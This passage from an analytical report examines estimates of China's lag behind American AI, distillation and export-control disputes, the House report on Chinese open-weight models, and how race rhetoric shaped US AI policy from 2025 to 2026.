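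New defences against distillation may soon test these figures. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If the institute is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months over the next few generations of models, compared with an estimate of nine months that Ahmed reported in November. But the Commerce Department restricted rented chips at the same time, so a longer lag wouldn't show which measure had worked. Chinese laboratories may also adapt by training on the code a model writes and the actions it takes on a customer's computer, which companies can't hide the way they hide its reasoning.

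### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in American products. The Select Committee announced it in a press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The two committees had begun work in April and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

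They found that Chinese models were "already widely used across the American economy", but that much of the use was hard to track. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Three companies that attracted a congressional inquiry can't show how common this is among American firms. Chinese models have often ranked highest by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, though its users may care more about price than large companies do. But a firm can download a model, adapt it and rename it without telling anyone, so visible use is probably an undercount.

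The reasons for adoption are clearer than its extent. The committees cite low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier, and they concede that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. They also call China's free distribution of models a deliberate strategy to create dependence. The State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", but companies short of money and chips would have good reason to give models away even without such a plan.

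### The House report's two claims

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee wrote that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees also wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

For the first claim, the committees cite federal investigations, including the September advisory. These are much better evidence that the campaigns took place than of what effect they had. In the same finding, the committees complain that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Those firms sell the data voluntarily, so counting the sales with extraction makes the theft look larger. The committees held classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may have stronger evidence than they could publish.

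The committees' main evidence for the second claim is a September report by an American developer they don't name. It found that Zhipu's (Z.ai's) newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That is a lag of five months instead of six, but British testers had already measured four to seven months in July, so the six-month margin was never dependable. The real change was that the trailing model could now build complete cyberattacks, and anyone can download it. The committees say removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars.

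The two claims are consistent, since a company that copies quickly can stay close behind. But the cyber example fits the first claim poorly. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so Zhipu is unlikely to have queried it through thousands of fake accounts. Zhipu may have learned from other American models, and skill at ordinary coding carries over to attacking software. Unless it had unreported access to Mythos Preview, it must also have done much of the work itself.

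The claims support different policies. If China depends on extraction, blocking accounts and punishing the companies should put it further behind. The United States could also slow down or delay releases without losing much of its lead, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. ChinaTalk makes this argument, and Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier who can't overtake the boat. If dangerous Chinese models are already public, it is too late to stop them by preventing distillation, and defenders need to find and fix weaknesses faster. The committees recommended both penalties for extraction and better sharing of threat information.

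They also pointed to South Korea, where hackers broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case supports spending on defence, but it is weak evidence about the six-month margin, because the models that the committees compared with Mythos Preview were not DeepSeek's. An attacker may not need a model near the frontier to get past weak defences.

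## 2025 to 2026: how the assessments entered race language and policy

In 2025 and 2026, American officials and companies cited Chinese progress in support of very different AI policies. News of that progress may have changed some of their positions, but it also strengthened their case for policies they already wanted.

Dates help to tell these apart, because a request made before DeepSeek released R1 can't have been a response to it. It also helps to check whether a policy changes when the assessment does. An official who would cut regulation whether China was three months or three years behind isn't relying on the estimate. But a new argument can still help an old request if the argument persuades the people who decide.

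### What OpenAI wanted before and after R1

In February 2025 the White House asked for public comments on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March that America still led in AI, but that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It reasonably judged R1 noteworthy as a gauge of the competition rather than for its abilities, which it rated no better than those of several American models. OpenAI then asked the government to shield AI companies from state laws, protect their freedom to train on copyrighted works and support the building of data centres and power lines.

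Much of this list predated R1. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) came out on 13 January, a week before the model. In it, OpenAI called AI a race that America "can and must win" and proposed exempting companies that volunteered for federal security testing from state rules on the same risks. It also warned that $175 billion of waiting investment would flow to China-backed projects if the United States didn't attract it. In March, OpenAI acknowledged that its proposals derived from the January document, with the copyright section updated.

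Others had noticed the change in OpenAI's position before R1. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in January that the company had stressed the need for oversight two years earlier and was now "borrowing the language of the right". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* traces the timing of the March proposal to Trump's January order for an action plan. Sam Altman had cited Chinese competition in arguing both for and against regulation. In 2023 he warned senators about it while asking them to regulate AI. Fortune (2025) contrasts his many earlier calls for regulation with the company's new request for protection from it.

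OpenAI's argument about state laws has some logic. The company cited a count of 781 AI bills introduced in US states that year, and states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. But Insurance Journal reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also described relief from "the state stuff" as part of the incentive for companies to let the federal government review their models. That bargain would appeal to OpenAI equally without Chinese competition.

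OpenAI's copyright argument was weaker. American companies rely on fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI wrote that if they lost it while Chinese developers used whatever data they liked, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, dismissed as absurd the suggestion that America would lose at once if companies had to pay for licences. Licences would raise costs, especially for small companies, but the data would still be for sale. DeepSeek is also mixed evidence for OpenAI's case. It trained V3 partly on e-books, but R1's advance came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which needs little copyrighted text.

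OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and warned that Beijing could make the company manipulate its models to cause harm. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger thezvi objected that nobody can alter an open model after someone has downloaded it, or steal data from a copy running on the user's own machine. Both objections are sound, although a developer could still hide a flaw in a model before releasing it.

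### The H20

One request did follow from what R1 had shown, OpenAI's suggestion that export controls could cover chips needed for large-scale inference and reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, Anthropic made the point about Nvidia's H20, which it said was very good at generating text, a basic part of reinforcement learning. R1 generated many answers to each question during training, so a chip that is poor at ordinary training but fast at generating text is much more useful for making reasoning models than for making older models.

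Officials who understood this had a new reason to restrict the H20, and the administration did so in April 2025. Three months later it let sales resume, though there was no sign that the chip had become less useful to China. Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. The assessment may have helped bring about the ban, but it didn't keep the ban out of trade bargaining.

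### One claim, opposite requests

According to Platformer, both OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before DeepSeek was widely known. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models and feared that the government might restrict this. It wrote that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race and let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones, and asked the government to expand its capacity to test models.

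Executives and senators added further requests at a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, published. The table shows how people drew different policies from the same claim, that China was close behind:

| Who | What they wanted | Why a narrow lead was said to require it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No state laws on the security of frontier models | They would slow American companies but not Chinese ones |
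| Meta | No export controls on open-weight models | Developers would build on DeepSeek's models instead |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on the H20 | The chip suits the method behind R1 |
| Nvidia | Chip sales to China | Controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance |
| AMD and Microsoft | Wider exports of American AI technology | Countries that can't get American technology will use Chinese |
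| Senator Maria Cantwell | Continued federal research money | It helps in computing power, algorithms and data |

Some of these policies are compatible, but Anthropic's and Nvidia's are not. The two companies disagree about what chip sales do, so a better estimate of the gap wouldn't settle their dispute. Every speaker in the table also needs a claim about what makes the gap grow or shrink, and the evidence for that claim is usually weaker than the evidence for the gap.

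In testimony to the House science committee, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress asked what the DeepSeek episode could teach, then recommended public investment and federal action on research, energy and talent. Many of his recommendations came from the institute's submission on the Action Plan.

### "Winning the AI Race"

The Senate committee called its May hearing "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and he asked the four witnesses who was ahead and how close China was. He later told Fox News Digital that losing would be "catastrophic".

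Altman said America led by "not a huge amount of time" and asked for infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Lisa Su of AMD, which competes with Nvidia, said America led in chips but warned that "even if you don't have the best chips, you can get a lot done". Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs AI data centres, called the difficulty of building large projects an "Achilles heel". Brad Smith of Microsoft called the race close and thought the outcome would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, since 78% of people live in neither country.

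None of the four gave a number, so a senator who wanted to know how far behind China was would have learned very little. Each recommended something their own company needed, though they may well have known those needs best. Dawn's *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025) describes an industry that had "seized on" DeepSeek to lobby for more favourable policies.

The warning about losing to China was aimed at a proposal that nobody present seemed to support. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Brian Schatz, a Democrat, then said he didn't think anybody on his side was proposing European-style approval. Altman told him that self-regulation wasn't sufficient and that "some policy is good". Altman had also agreed with Amy Klobuchar, another Democrat, that rules should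 depend on risk.

Cruz also attacked President Biden's worldwide licensing system for chips, which he said would have "handed over key markets to China". Trump had confirmed before the hearing that he would rescind it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked the administration to keep the system's three tiers and move more countries into the top one, also with the aim of beating China.

### The Action Plan

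Trump ordered an AI action plan on 23 January 2025, four days before the stock market reacted to DeepSeek. The White House published it six months later as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the heading "Winning the Race". Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, wrote that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomed the plan in the same terms.

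Yet the White House named no Chinese model in the plan and did not estimate the gap. It said America led the world in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models. It said America was behind in electricity, because China had expanded its grid while American capacity stagnated, and in scientific data, where rivals had "raced ahead". The comparison of power grids is concrete and supports the plan's call for faster permits. But Trump was already pursuing more electricity before the shock, having declared a national energy emergency on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1.

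The companies' China arguments had mixed results. OpenAI and others got strong support for building data centres. The White House was more cautious on state laws. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, but said Washington shouldn't interfere with "prudent laws". The plan has no proposal on copyright, despite OpenAI's warning that the race depended on it. The administration seems to have accepted the China argument where it supported policies Trump already favoured.

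DeepSeek may have had more influence on the passages about open models. The White House wrote that such models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", and it wanted the leading ones to be American. It also directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship, security flaws and capability. Few Americans had used a Chinese model before R1, so testing them would have seemed much less urgent a year earlier.

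The White House wrote that denying computing power to adversaries was a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". It proposed checking where exported chips were and extending export controls to more of the parts inside chipmaking machines. In the same month, it let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, so belief in a race evidently didn't determine which chips officials allowed to be sold.

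### State laws and the Genesis Mission

The fight over state AI laws tested whether the China argument could persuade people who didn't already agree. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and even Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal. Senators had been hearing about DeepSeek for five months, but concerns about children, artists and states' rights outweighed the China argument.

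The administration tried again to override state AI laws in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order again invoked a race with America's adversaries. But the government's assessments had become no more alarming, since CAISI's tests that autumn had found the best American models clearly ahead. If a narrow lead had been the reason for overriding state laws, those findings should have weakened the case.

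Supporters could reasonably reply that heavy regulation would threaten even a comfortable lead. But that argument doesn't depend on any finding about China, and they could have made it in 2023, when most experts thought China was years behind.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI in one research platform. The order said America was in a race for technological dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The USCC had made the same comparison in its 2024 recommendation, but it wanted a programme to acquire AGI, while Genesis was meant to speed up science.

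Most of the executive order's measures were already in the White House's July Action Plan, which proposed automated laboratories, better scientific datasets and secure computing at the Energy Department. The plan said, without citing evidence, that rivals were ahead in scientific data, which gave the White House some reason to compare the US with China. But better datasets and shared computers would help American scientists regardless of China's progress. Race language probably mattered more for funding, because an executive order can't appropriate money, and competition with China is one of the few arguments for research spending that appeals to both parties.

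### Kimi K3: the second shock

The reaction to Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 was faster than the reaction to R1. Within hours, K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a popular ranking of coding models. Two days later, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report, "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that a gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

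He had a good case on one measure, because the only two models Artificial Analysis ranked above K3 were very new. But the British and American cyber tests published five days after his report put K3 well behind, and newer American models soon pushed it down the ranking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

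White House adviser David Sacks argued that K3 showed the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, NDTV reported. K3 didn't change his policy. The administration had opposed such regulation since its first day in office, before it reacted to DeepSeek, and it kept that position both when its own testers found a clear American lead and when the lead seemed to vanish.

His argument was also hard to reconcile with another White House claim from that month, that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips and on data taken from American laboratories. If that was how Moonshot had caught up, lighter regulation would do little to restore the lead, because faster American progress would give Chinese companies more to copy. Better security and tighter enforcement would help more. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, called K3 a genuinely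 capable model. If Ball was right and the achievement was largely Moonshot's own, Sacks had a stronger case for speed, but he would still have had to show which American rules were causing the delay, since heavy regulation in China hadn't stopped Moonshot.

The US government took about eight months to publish its first test of R1, but only a week to publish one of K3. The policy debate also became more practical. In January 2025, people argued about whether DeepSeek was lying and whether the export controls had failed. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, lists three questions that officials faced after K3: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get the rest of the world to use American AI. These questions would matter whether Chinese models lagged by six weeks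 or six months.

Many people again mistook a high ranking for proof that China had caught up in AI as a whole. Less than two days after launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had nearly exhausted its computing capacity. DeepSeek's outages in January 2025 had been an earlier sign of the same weakness. Asked about American policy a few days after his report, Fedasiuk told the South China Morning Post, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

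### Whether talk makes the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, has criticised race language for years. In a 2018 paper, he and his colleague Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one. They argued that talk alone can make each side afraid of the other, so that laboratories cut corners on safety and governments refuse to cooperate. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh called the US-Chinese race to superintelligence a dangerous fiction. He saw little evidence that China was in such a race and feared that acting as if it were could start one.

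China's State Council first set 2030 as a target for AI innovation, and American intelligence agencies later treated it as the date for displacing the United States. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that American companies were approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". An industrial target had become the deadline of a race to AGI, although nobody had produced new evidence about what Chinese leaders wanted.

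People also meant different things by "race". At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz meant a struggle over the global order, while Smith meant competition for market share abroad. The Republican senator Tim Sheehy worried that the winner might not be a government. Schatz told the witnesses that "we need to understand what we're racing for". Without an agreed goal, nobody can show that the race is over or that a policy failed to win it, so people can keep arguing for speed indefinitely.

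Critics of Ó hÉigeartaigh's view can answer that the rivalry is real whatever Americans call it, and that milder language in Washington wouldn't have stopped what China was doing. The State Council set its goals before most of the American race talk began. China has spent heavily on chips, its military wants AI, and its laboratories are trying to build AGI. According to Gertz in *미 의회 보고서, 중국의 미국 교란 및 글로벌 확장 가속화를 경고(Ⅰ)*, the USCC wrote in its 2026 report that Beijing had kept up cyber operations against American infrastructure and AI-enhanced influence campaigns even while it managed relations with Washington.

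Chinese officials also worry about what American models can do, not only about American speeches. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. The Associated Press reported that he named Claude and GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find and exploit security flaws.

This reply shows that the two countries are rivals, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is narrower. Rivals can compete for decades without believing that whoever builds one system first will win everything. His suggestion that talk could start the race is weaker, because it is hard to test. It would be convincing if China concentrated chips or money on AGI and officials justified the decision by pointing to American plans. The American cases do support a more modest version of his argument. OpenAI's requests, the campaign against state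 laws and Sacks's response to K3 all drew on race language, and in each case the policy stayed much the same while the evidence about China changed.

### Slowing down

In September 2026 the debate turned to whether the United States should slow AI development. The heads of leading American laboratories called for a more cautious pace, but Trump refused. That month the United States and China also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

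The size of the lead matters more here than in most of the earlier disputes, because it limits how long one side can slow down alone. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *T* the length of the slowdown, and *s* and *c* the speeds of American and Chinese progress as shares of their former pace. The lead afterwards, counted in months of progress at the old pace, is

$$L' = L - (c - s)\,T$$

Suppose the American lead is 6.5 months, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for late 2026. If American laboratories worked at half speed for six months and Chinese ones didn't slow, the lead would fall to 3.5 months. If the Americans stopped completely, it would fall to half a month. Trump's refusal makes sense if he expects China to keep going at full speed.

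If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying, however, they would slow down too. At 80% of their former speed, they would cut the American lead only to 4.7 months. Many American officials have accused these laboratories of copying without accepting this consequence.

If both countries slowed by the same amount, the lead wouldn't change. A narrow gap is therefore a reason for America to try to slow together with China rather than alone, so the dialogue has a purpose even for people who want America to stay ahead. Slowing together would work only if each side could tell how fast the other was moving, and American estimates of the Chinese lag still differ by several months.

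Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Days earlier, the USCC had warned in its annual report that their previous summits had not reduced Beijing's efforts to weaken the United States. The report's examples, such as cyber operations and attempts to co-opt American officials, are good reasons not to rely on a Chinese promise to slow down, but weaker reasons to reject an agreement that Washington could verify itself, for instance by monitoring the largest data centres.
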